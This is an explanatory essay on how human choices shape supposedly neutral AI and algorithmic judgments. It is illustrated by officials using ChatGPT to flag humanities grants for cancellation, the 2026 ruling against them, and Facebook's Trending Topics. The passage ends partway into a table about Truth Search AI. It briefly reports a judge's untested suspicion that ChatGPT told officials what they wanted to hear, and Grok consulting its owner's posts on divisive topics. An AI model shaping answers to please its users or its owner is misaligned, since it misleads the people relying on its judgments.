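# Claims that AI judgments are neutral, and the human choices behind them

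## What a claim of neutrality says and where human choices enter

Banks, exam boards, government departments, newspapers and social media companies now use machines to make some of their judgments. Formulas score borrowers. Language models, which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive, sort posts and mark essays. In 2025, officials used ChatGPT to help pick humanities grants to cancel. Institutions often make a neutrality claim about the results, saying they are unbiased, objective or impartial because a machine produced them.

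A claim that an AI judgment is neutral may be true of the machine and still mislead about the verdict. People decided what the machine would examine, which sources it would count as evidence, what criteria it would apply and what score would have consequences. If those decisions are slanted, a machine that follows them faithfully will reproduce the slant in a verdict that appears to be the machine's own.

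### Four things "neutral" can mean

An employer might use a program to reject every applicant whose work history has a gap of more than six months. People may call the program neutral because it applies the same rule to everyone, including an applicant whose father knows the recruiter. They may also mean that it has no personal interest in who gets the job. This second kind of neutrality appeals to governments with a corruption problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions that Albania's government claimed to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement. Software can't take bribes, though the people who write its instructions might. Human judges are also subject to a framework of accountability, and it is unclear what would replace it when an AI arbiter gets a case wrong.

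Parents who took time out and people who have been ill are more likely than others to have gaps in their work history. A rule that rejects applicants for such gaps therefore turns away a larger share of them than of other applicants who would have done the job equally well. Its error rates differ across groups, so it is not what many statisticians mean by an unbiased system. Where the law protects the group, lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a rule that is neutral on its face burdens that group more than others.

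Equal error can mean several things, and they can conflict. Take a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an applicant will quit within a year. The score should be calibrated, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 quit, whichever group they belong to. Quitters should also have the same average score in both groups, and so should stayers. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that no score can do all of this unless the two groups quit at the same rate or the prediction is perfect. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of quitters in it. So if p is the share of quitters, x the average score of stayers and y the average score of quitters, then (1 − p)x + py = p. If the groups differ in p but share x and y, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Suppose half of one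 group and a quarter of the other quit, and quitters average 0.7 in both. Stayers then average 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Someone has to decide whether to accept that stayers in one group are rated three times as risky as stayers in the other, or give up calibration. An employer could also set a separate cut-off for each group to equalize the rates of wrongful rejection, but then it would no longer hold everyone to the same rule.

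The most demanding meaning of neutrality is that the rule contains no value over which reasonable people disagree. The employer's rule counts unbroken employment as a merit, which plenty of people would dispute. Even a lottery among the applicants, which applies one rule, has no interest in the outcome and errs equally often in every group, reflects the view that merit should count for nothing. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the example of the word "qualified", which can mean productive, good for the team or able to lead. A manager who asks a language model for the most qualified candidate may get one name back, with no sign that the reply rests on only one of these meanings. They call this "normative smuggling". Hardly any rule that decides something people care about passes this test, so an institution that has shown its rule to be uniform, or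 its program to be disinterested, has not yet shown that the rule is free of disputed values.

### Where people choose

Many of the newer systems are model judges, which are language models that score or classify things against written criteria. Someone writes the model's instructions, called a prompt, which contain the rubric (the criteria and any weights), the item to judge and the required form of the answer, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a yes or no. The model then writes its reply one fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far, based on what it learned in training. Ordinary software extracts the number or label and acts on it. If a word in the rubric is open to interpretation and the prompt does not define it, its meaning comes from the model's training.

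In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". It asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of having staff review each book. Gur-Arieh and her colleagues observe that the Bible contains passages that allude to such acts, and a yes or no answer hides that it is a borderline case.

A change of rubric gives the same model a different job. In *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, the working assumption is that a new rubric changes the measurement even when the model stays fixed. And a judge cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks, the failure at issue in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026). But the rubric is only one of six places where people's choices enter:

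1. The question, or target variable: the measurable outcome that stands in for what the institution cares about. "A good employee" might become "still here after a year" or "rated highly by a manager", and these pick out different people.
2. The tracking list: the outlets, keywords, people or topics that decide what the system examines at all.
3. The source default: the sources a system treats as evidence unless someone changes them. Reporters found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched the platform X for Musk's own posts when they asked it about divisive topics, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount.
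4. The rubric and its weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show two answers trading places, 0.70 against 0.30 and then the reverse, under two sets of weights that the same rubric allows; a judge that names a winner anyway, without stating the premise it added, commits what they call silent value completion.
5. The model. Different models carry different implicit definitions of "hate speech", according to research that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, and AI judgments of people vary significantly from one model to another, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026).
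6. The cut-off, the score above or below which something happens. Lowering a pass mark from 70 to 65 changes nobody's score and a good many people's results.

### Two newspapers and a flawless checker

Suppose a media watchdog wants to know which of two news outlets makes more mistakes. Each outlet publishes 1,000 stories, with 50 errors spread evenly across them. The watchdog's tracking list includes 800 stories from the first outlet and 200 from the second, perhaps because the first has a better feed or someone chose keywords that suit its subjects. The checker finds every error in the stories it reads and invents none, so it reports 40 errors at the first outlet and 10 at the second.

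The watchdog can now truthfully announce that an impartial system applied one standard to both outlets, made no mistakes, and found four times as many errors at the first, yet the outlets are equally accurate. If the watchdog also labels any outlet with more than 20 errors "unreliable", only the first gets the label.

A less accurate checker would produce the same ratio. If it missed one error in ten and wrongly flagged one sound story in a hundred, it would report about 44 errors against 11, which is still four to one. The list of stories determines that ratio, so improving the checker would not change it.

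Dividing by the number of stories watched helps here, since 40 in 800 and 10 in 200 are both 5%, but only if the watched stories are typical of their outlet. If the 200 from the second outlet are mostly short agency reports with two errors among them, its rate is 1%, and the other 48 errors are in 800 stories that nobody checked. To see this, a reader would need the list of watched stories and how someone chose them, which an error count alone leaves out.

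The same is true of real counts. The historian of science Theodore Porter recalls in *Our touching faith in numbers* that Donald Trump realised during the Covid-19 epidemic that he could lower the measured number of cases by testing less.

### Deciding without seeming to decide

In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, Porter (2020) argued that quantitative rigour grows out of political and social pressure. The more usual explanation for why officials like numbers is that calculation worked in physics and other fields copied it. Porter described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", because people who are not trusted to use their own judgment must show that they followed a rule.

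Porter's best example, in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), is a dispute between two government agencies over dams. In his account, a 1936 act allowed the US Army Corps of Engineers to build flood-control works only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Utilities and railways, which resented public power stations and canals, challenged the Corps's calculations before Congress, and the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail. On the Kings River in California, the Corps then came into conflict with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built dams for irrigation. A presidential directive ruled that the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits should decide which agency got the project, but the agencies counted benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and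 the fight went on for more than a decade. Both agencies calculated by rule but disagreed about which rule to use, and the dispute ended in a push for uniform methods.

In 2005 the physicist J. Hirsch proposed the h-index, the highest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each, as a way to compare scientists "in an unbiased way". Jensen, Rouquier and Croissant (2008), in *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions*, tested it on about 600 researchers at the French research agency CNRS. It did better overall than the other indicators they tested but recovered only half of the actual promotions. An earlier study had classed committee decisions that departed from the index as errors. Jensen and his colleagues object that the index has its own biases, arguably more systematic than the committees', because it ignores the number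 of co-authors and teams can cite themselves. Classing the committees' departures as errors depends on a prior choice to judge scientists by citations.

People in the insurance industry have described their work both as a matter of judgment and as objective calculation. When a Victorian parliamentary committee asked how the state could tell a sound insurance company from a bad one, experienced actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, answered that this took judgment and that no fixed procedure would do it, according to a review of Porter's book on the blog Surfing Complexity. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes how American life insurance corporations began in 1881 to charge African American policyholders more and justified this by differences in average mortality. Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill in 1884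 to forbid the practice. His opponents cited death statistics, while he and his allies talked about what African Americans' future could be, and the bill passed. In the 1970s, when civil rights and feminist activists attacked the pricing of insurance by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk, and presented its sorting of customers as objective and apolitical. By the early 1980s it had defeated the campaign for a federal law on unisex insurance.

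The insurers' tables may have been accurate, but a table of deaths can't show whether a person should pay for the average risk of a group she was born into.

### The case for rules

The evidence against expert judgment is strong, and none of this makes discretion the better choice. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula, on questions such as who would succeed in training or return to crime. In all but one, the formula did as well or better. In 1979 another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed that such formulas beat the experts even with equal weights, or with random weights that had the right sign. He argued that people are good at choosing which factors matter but bad at combining them.

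Experts also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, far more than their employers suppose. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters. The executives expected any two underwriters' premiums to differ by around 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A customer's price depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file, and a fixed rule removes that variation.

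Porter agrees with much of this. He told Adam Florin in an interview that one should not idealise a welfare office where a few people hand out benefits based on their own sense of who needs them. He said they may give more weight to the suffering of people near them, and that such a system is especially bad for people whom others see as different.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, provided that their builders keep records and the law lets outsiders see them. A manager who turns down a candidate may not know her own reasons, and can always offer respectable ones. But whoever builds a hiring algorithm has to choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data. An investigator can examine each of these choices and rerun the program with one of them changed.

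These findings carry over only partly to a model judge. Meehl's formulas predicted outcomes that could be checked later, so anyone could count the errors, but no later event shows whether an essay was "insightful" or a news story "slanted". Dawes's weights are few enough to read at a glance, whereas nobody can tell from a language model's reply how it weighed one criterion against another. In Dawes's explanation, people still choose what to look at, and a neutrality claim tends to hide that choice. The research supports consistent rules that others can inspect much more than it supports calling a verdict impartial because software delivered it.

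### Whether people believe it

People's trust in machines is limited. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans thought that computer programs will always reflect some human bias, while 40% thought that designers could avoid it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review that cites these figures, also describes a 2018 experiment in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones in hiring and evaluating work. People accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for moral evaluation, according to the survey of research in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports an online experiment with just over 200 people in Britain and Germany. More than 60% preferred an AI to a human for decisions about redistributing money, but participants rated the AI's decisions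 as less fair.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people have in mind when asked. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered experiment that the university's Florian Stoeckel and his colleagues ran with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring from AI systems and from human recruiters, in random order. Those who considered human recruiters first worried less about AI, and those who considered AI first worried more about human recruiters. An institution that introduces its AI system by reminding people of human bias can therefore make them worry less about the system, whatever it is like.

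Whether people find an AI's decision fairer than a human's also depends on whether it goes their way. Chao and Choi (2026) report six experiments in which people imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their project, with a bonus or promotion at stake. A human manager or an AI then decided for or against them. People found favorable decisions fair from either source, but they found unfavorable ones fairer from the AI and were readier to accept them. The paper behind the article, *For me or against me?*, reports 2,794 participants in total and attributes the effect to a belief that AI is unemotional. Participants in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) similarly saw AI as driven by reason and humans by emotion.

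Participants only imagined these losses, and someone who has really lost a promotion may be less accepting. The pattern is still awkward, because the people most inclined to see the AI as impartial were those with a reason to appeal. Chao and Choi removed the AI's advantage just by reminding participants that algorithms often copy human biases.

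## How ChatGPT was used to cancel humanities grants, 2025–2026

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds archives, translations, museum exhibitions and history books. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders received notice that their funding, worth over $100 million in total, had ended. Two officials had drawn up the lists of grants to cancel, using ChatGPT to assess whether many of the projects related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which President Trump's new administration opposed. Scholars' associations and authors sued, and the government had to provide emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon used this evidence to reconstruct what the officials did.

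The two officials told the chatbot to answer "factually" and passed its answers on as reasons for cancelling grants, though they never advertised ChatGPT as impartial. The government later made an indirect claim of neutrality when it suggested in court that any bias had been ChatGPT's.

### The lists before ChatGPT

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to list the grant holders they had paid "to provide or advance" DEI, and to end such grants as far as the law allowed. The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the order did not define DEI. NEH staff then reviewed only the awards made since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, and rated each one low, medium, high or "N/A" for DEI and a few related subjects. The staff had to decide what counted as DEI or a related subject.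 They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Trump had set up, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had ever worked in government, run a grant program or reviewed a humanities project. Fox had already searched the public descriptions of NEH grants for words that he called "Detection Codes". The list included "gay", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "tribal", but not "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. The "Craziest Grants" included a virtual-reality tour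 of Mesa Verde and another ancient site, with Native American descendants as guides.

One of Fox's codes was "tribal", a word that also appears in the law governing the NEH. In that law, Congress lists the cultures of minority, inner city, rural and tribal communities among the things the agency should support. Nothing in the evidence suggests that either man had read the law.

Accounts differ on how much the keyword list mattered. Fox says he discarded it. The association replies that he emailed the spreadsheet to himself on 3 April, the day he finished sending out the cancellations. McMahon treats the codes as criteria Fox actually used.

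### One question, 1,162 times

Fox put the grants that NEH staff had flagged straight onto his DEI list. To find more to cancel among those they had rated "N/A", he submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT, each with the same prompt. It began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox told ChatGPT to "respond factually in less than 120 characters", to start with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation, and to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

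Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, so its meaning depended on the model's training. He testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. A colleague given the same question would probably have asked him what he meant by DEI.

Fox asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all" to DEI, which set the lowest possible threshold. Trump's order was about money paid to provide or advance DEI, and the acting head of the NEH said his staff rated how far grants promoted it. One of the 1,162 grants was for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, translated from Yiddish and Russian with notes. It would take some arguing to show that translating these stories advances a DEI program. But they are by members of a minority and about its persecution, so it is hard to say that they have no relation to DEI at all. ChatGPT answered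 yes, because the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR". That was a defensible answer to the question, but it was Fox who decided that so slight a connection should count against a book.

The staff had used four ratings, but ChatGPT could give only two answers, with no way to say that a case was unclear or that the question needed a definition. The 120-character limit left room for about twenty words of explanation. The instruction to respond "factually" could only make the reply sound more settled than it was, because whether a project relates to an undefined idea is not yet a question of fact.

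ChatGPT was also given little information, because Fox and Cavanaugh worked from the short descriptions in the spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that they did not look at grant applications, project websites or anything the NEH's own reviewers had written, though he thought the descriptions thorough. People who apply for public money tend to write about access and inclusion whatever their subject, and a model given only a summary may give those words too much weight. ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's planned pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton to DEI because the description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience.

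Some of the other answers are harder to explain. McMahon lists these among the projects that ChatGPT connected with DEI:

| What the grant was for | The connection, according to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrating the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
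| A scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | "Contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced officials to favor plastics |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | Improving the well-being of students preparing for health careers |

The plastics answer also broke two instructions that anyone could check, because it ran to nearly 180 characters and began with "This description". Sorting the column by length would have revealed the excess length.

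McMahon suspects that the repeated requests led ChatGPT to give officials the reasons for canceling grants that they seemed to want. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the model sometimes answered no. A discussion program on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas got a "No" because it "focuses on veterans". A discussion series on Chinese American veterans got a "Yes" because it would recognize their contributions, "in line with the principles of DEI". Both projects were about people who had served in American wars, and the same prompt separated them by ethnicity, as a question about DEI could be expected to do.

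### From answers to cancellations

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He combined them with the staff's ratings to produce a list of 1,057 grants marked "Yes" for DEI, so that total is not a count of ChatGPT's answers alone.

The list went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that a chatbot had written the rationales. Under oath he rejected several of them. One was for a project to digitize African-American newspapers from California, which ChatGPT had linked to DEI for "preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". He also agreed that the rationale for a grant to digitize old medical flap books, whose pages have parts that lift up, mischaracterized the grant.

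On 1 April he had asked Fox to let projects continue where the rationale itself showed no DEI component, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox has called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

The officials then turned to the Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Cavanaugh testified that the officials presumed these grants wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities. About 40 grants survived, including those for the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. McDonald could not explain why some projects were on the list to keep and similar ones were not.

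Accounts of the case cite a figure of 97%, which the association's brief gives as the share of grants active on 1 April that had been cancelled by 3 April. McMahon states no percentage, but her counts of about 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel and about 40 spared give 97.4%. The figure does not measure what share of grants ChatGPT linked to DEI or how often ChatGPT was right.

These numbers suggest that ChatGPT's answers changed the outcome for few grants. A "Yes" meant cancellation, since Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could go on the "keep" list. But the officials also cancelled about 420 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI mark, so a "No" from ChatGPT would have saved fewer than one grant in ten. ChatGPT mostly provided a reason for each cancellation, which fits Fox's testimony that he used it to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

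The grant holders did not see those reasons. Fox sent them nearly identical letters from an address outside the NEH's own email system, with McDonald's signature, which he had not typed. The letters said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. They did not mention ChatGPT. When the plaintiffs sued, the government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which mentioned keywords or AI. McMahon issued a preliminary order against the cancellations in 2025 without knowing about ChatGPT's part in them. That part came to light only after she ordered the government to complete the record and it produced about 3,700 more documents.

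### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon decided *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She ruled against the government on three grounds.

1. DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council, and gave DOGE none. McDonald's name was on the letters, but Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions and overruled him.
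2. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The officials had picked out some projects for a viewpoint they associated with DEI, and others because the Biden administration had funded them.
3. They violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment, because the officials had sorted projects by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics.

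The government replied that it need not pay for every kind of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it keep abortion out of a federally funded family-planning program. McMahon answered that Congress had written that limit into law. No law required the NEH to avoid DEI, and its own statute required it to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that "have traditionally been underrepresented". She accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but these grants had already been awarded.

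McMahon's free-speech ground covers even projects that express no view on DEI, such as a recording of the Boston Pops. She describes DEI as the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. She relies on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city demoted a police officer because it wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. The Supreme Court held that he could sue anyway, because what counted was the employer's motive. It therefore did not help the government whether ChatGPT's answers were right or wrong.

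McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and tell every affected grant holder about the ruling. She also barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds, or spending their money elsewhere because of the cancellations. She did not order immediate payment, since a claim for money owed under a grant may belong in another court. Because she had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class, the order also protects grant holders who did not sue.

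The day after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to Manila Bulletin's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, dated 30 June, reports that the NEH had begun to restore the grants. It mentions no appeal, but the government normally has 60 days to file one, and that period had not yet ended.

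### Whose classification it was

According to McMahon, the government argued that there was no real constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. In the parts of its brief that she quotes, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to "bring out the context" of the descriptions and to "inform" the DEI rationale. If ChatGPT only informed Fox, then he classified the grants, and the quotes undercut the argument she takes them to support.

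She compared the argument to the catchphrase of Geraldine Jones, a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who excused her behavior with "The devil made me do it." SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan, quotes the passage in its summary of the ruling. She also pointed to lawyers who have filed briefs with case citations that an AI invented. Courts punish these lawyers even when they blame ChatGPT.

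DOGE's choices shaped the result. It "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt", and set the criterion, which was whether a grant related at all to DEI. It then used ChatGPT's answers without any meaningful check. Fox defended those answers when lawyers questioned him. Asked about *My Underground Mother*, a documentary on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust, he said it was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalized female voices.

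Later in the ruling she says more generally that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes, and it cannot attribute them to an independent party. This would hold even if someone else had written the prompt, because it depends only on what the officials did with the answers.

### How far the reasoning reaches

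A single trial judge made the ruling, so other courts need not follow it. John Vile, who wrote the Free Speech Center's entry, thinks her remark about Geraldine Jones could well set a precedent in other AI cases. The constitutional rights she enforced also bind only governments. A private bank or newspaper that blames its software may be making just as poor an argument, but this ruling would not apply to it.

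A better prompt would not have saved the government's case. At his deposition, Fox in effect supplied the definition that his prompt lacked. He said that a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race", and he described a minority subject as one focused on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". If his prompt had asked whether each project focused on a particular ethnicity, culture or gender, ChatGPT might not have flagged the Boston Pops, but it would still have flagged the Soviet Jewish anthology, and the officials would have put an unconstitutional test in writing. McMahon said expressly that it did not matter whether the DEI label was correct. A more precise prompt would help only if it used a lawful criterion, such as whether a grant holder had filed the financial report that the law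 requires, and only if someone with the authority to cancel grants applied that criterion.

If an agency hired a contractor to pick the model, write the prompt and return a list of grants to cancel, part of McMahon's first reason would no longer apply, because the agency would not have formulated the prompt. Her general rule would still apply once the agency acted on the list. A contractor is a better candidate for an independent party than a chatbot, because a company can make its own decisions and answer for them in court. But the agency would still be ending the grant, and if it had asked for a list of DEI projects, the forbidden criterion would also be the agency's. McMahon did not have to decide whether the contractor would share the blame.

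The hardest case would arise if the NEH bought a program to score projects for "scholarly quality" and nobody at the agency knew that the vendor's default settings marked down work on minority subjects. Under McMahon's rule, the scores become the agency's own once it uses them, but that alone does not make their use illegal. Viewpoint discrimination depends on the government's reason for acting, and here the agency's reason would have been innocent. Disparate impact does not violate equal protection without a discriminatory purpose. If the program used race as an explicit input, a court might treat the scores as a racial classification whatever the agency's motives. If the slant came from patterns in the model's training, the plaintiffs would have to show intent, and they might find none.

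McMahon held it against Fox that he took no steps to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by race. When lawyers asked whether he had taken any to prevent sex discrimination, he said that it "didn't matter". But there was plenty of other evidence of what Fox was trying to do, so the ruling does not establish that carelessness alone would be enough.

Grant holders harmed by a default setting might do better under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for their actions. An agency that did not know how its program arrived at a score would struggle to meet that standard, whatever its motives. The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs brought a claim under the Act, but McMahon left it undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants.

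## News products and the sources they count: Trending Topics, Truth Search AI and Objection

People who get news through someone else's software are in much the same position as an agency that buys a scoring program without knowing its default settings. They see a list of topics, an answer with links, or a verdict on an article, but they seldom see the choices someone made about which outlets to monitor and how much weight to give each kind of source.

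### Facebook's Trending Topics, 2014–2018

In January 2014 Facebook added a small box called Trending Topics that listed subjects in the news. It told users the box showed what had "recently become popular on Facebook". That July it contracted the consulting firm Accenture to supply reviewers, who checked the topics and wrote a short description of each.

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported a former contractor's claim that Facebook's team had kept conservative news out of Trending Topics. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day. Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016) quotes Thune calling Facebook a "neutral and inclusive" platform that would abuse people's trust if it manipulated political discussion.

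Tom Stocky, who ran Facebook's search division, replied that the company did not insert stories artificially. Later that week The Guardian published the reviewers' guidelines, which Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook* set against his denial. Osofsky, in *Information About Trending Topics*, a statement he made as a Facebook vice president, still began with the software and said that eligible topics were "surfaced by our algorithms, not people". But he went on to describe how much people did, and Facebook (2016) gave more detail in a letter to Thune on 23 May. The process had six steps:

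1. Software read users' posts, predicted their subjects and flagged any subject that people had suddenly begun to post about more often.
2. Another program scanned RSS feeds, the lists of new headlines that news sites publish for other software to read. A subject could therefore reach the queue because selected news sites were covering it, even if few Facebook users were discussing it.
3. Reviewers rejected up to half of the queue as noise, duplicates or old news. People post "#lunch" around noon every day, for instance, and it is never news.
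4. Reviewers described each remaining topic. If at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand, the "Media 1K", had the story, they could state it without attributing it to anyone.
5. Reviewers compared the topic with the leading stories at ten outlets: four American newspapers (The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and USA Today), the broadcasters CNN, NBC, Fox and the BBC, and also The Guardian and BuzzFeed News. If it led at five of them they marked it "national", and if it led at all ten, "major". Either mark made users likelier to see it.
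6. Software chose which topics to show each user, mainly from that person's past activity.

Trending Topics used the feeds as a tracking list, the Media 1K as a default set of sources, and "five of ten" as a cut-off. Gizmodo reported that the feeds came from 1,000 publications, though Facebook's letter listed the feeds and the Media 1K separately. A former curator told Gizmodo that the feeds were meant "to push more hard news into people's feeds". That is a reasonable aim for an editor, but it is hard to reconcile with Facebook's claim that the box showed what was popular on the site.

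Even the first step depended on how Facebook defined "trending". The software looked for a rise in posts, so it could miss a subject that people kept discussing heavily for weeks. It missed the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot the teenager Michael Brown in 2014, and reviewers had to add the topic by hand.

### What Facebook's inquiry could find

Facebook told Thune that it had found no evidence of systematic political bias. Its staff had checked more than 600 decisions about the people and subjects named in the press, and had interviewed every current reviewer and some former ones. They also analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days, classing each topic as liberal or conservative by the politics that people posting about it declared on their profiles. Reviewers had accepted, sidelined and boosted liberal and conservative topics at almost the same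 rates, and topics popular with both sides did better than either kind.

This is decent evidence that the reviewers treated the two sides alike in the spring of 2016. It is weaker for 2014 and 2015, because the 90 days came later and the logs went back only to December 2014. The interviewers also worked for Facebook, the company accused of bias. Facebook reported that reviewers had accepted Senator Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times and Senator Rand Paul 50 times. It did not report how often the software had offered them, so nobody can calculate their acceptance rates.

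Equal approval rates also don't show what was in the queue. Suppose 300 liberal topics and 100 conservative ones reach the reviewers, who accept 60% of each. Users then see 180 liberal topics and 60 conservative ones, though the reviewers have no bias. The three-to-one ratio might reflect what people on Facebook were talking about or the choice of feeds. To tell which, Thune would have needed to know how many topics of each kind were in the queue and where they came from, but Facebook gave him only the rates.

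The inquiry did find one rule that could have hurt conservative stories without any reviewer intending it. Until July 2015, reviewers could accept a topic only if the first dozen posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified page. Facebook conceded that the rule may have delayed or blocked topics that major news organisations were not covering. In April 2015 the conservative comedian Steven Crowder posted a hidden-camera video in which he tried to buy a cake for a same-sex wedding at a Muslim-owned bakery. A reviewer flagged it to colleagues as "news we need" but added that the posts about it were not good enough yet. The reviewer seems to have wanted the story, but the rule kept it out. If conservative stories more often start at small outlets, the rule would have hurt them more than liberal ones, but Facebook did not measure whether it did.

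The top-ten list might have worked in a similar way. A story that interests only conservative outlets could hardly lead at five of those ten, while one that interests only liberal outlets might. Facebook's figures give this suspicion little support, since they show that it boosted liberal and conservative topics at nearly the same rate. But Facebook classed topics by who posted about them, so the figures might not show a slant in which version of the news it boosted.

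Facebook denied the bias but dropped the feeds, the Media 1K and the top-ten list. It also stopped letting reviewers reject a topic because it came from an "unreliable" site, saying this gave them too much discretion. In August 2016 it dismissed the reviewers who wrote the descriptions and relied more heavily on software. Within days Trending Topics was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. In January 2017 Facebook began to pick topics partly by how many publishers were posting about them, which made the selection depend again on the judgment of news outlets. It closed Trending Topics in June 2018, saying that people found it less and less useful.

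### Truth Search AI

In August 2025, Truth Social, the social network owned by President Trump's media company, Trump Media & Technology Group, launched a search tool called Truth Search AI. The tool writes an answer to a question and links to its sources. Its technology comes from Perplexity, which has a similar public search tool of its own. In the launch announcement from Trump Media (2025), Perplexity's chief business officer promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations".

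Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* describes a test its reporters ran when Truth Search AI launched. They put seven questions to it from a logged-in account, and to the free public version of Perplexity at about the same time. Six of the questions have answers on the public record.

| What Axios asked about | What an accurate answer contains |
|---|---|
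| The events of 6 January 2021 | Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol while Congress was certifying the election |
| Why Trump was impeached | In 2019 over his dealings with Ukraine, and in 2021 over the attack |
| The crimes he was convicted of | Falsifying business records, in New York in 2024 |
| Whether he lost the 2020 election | Yes |
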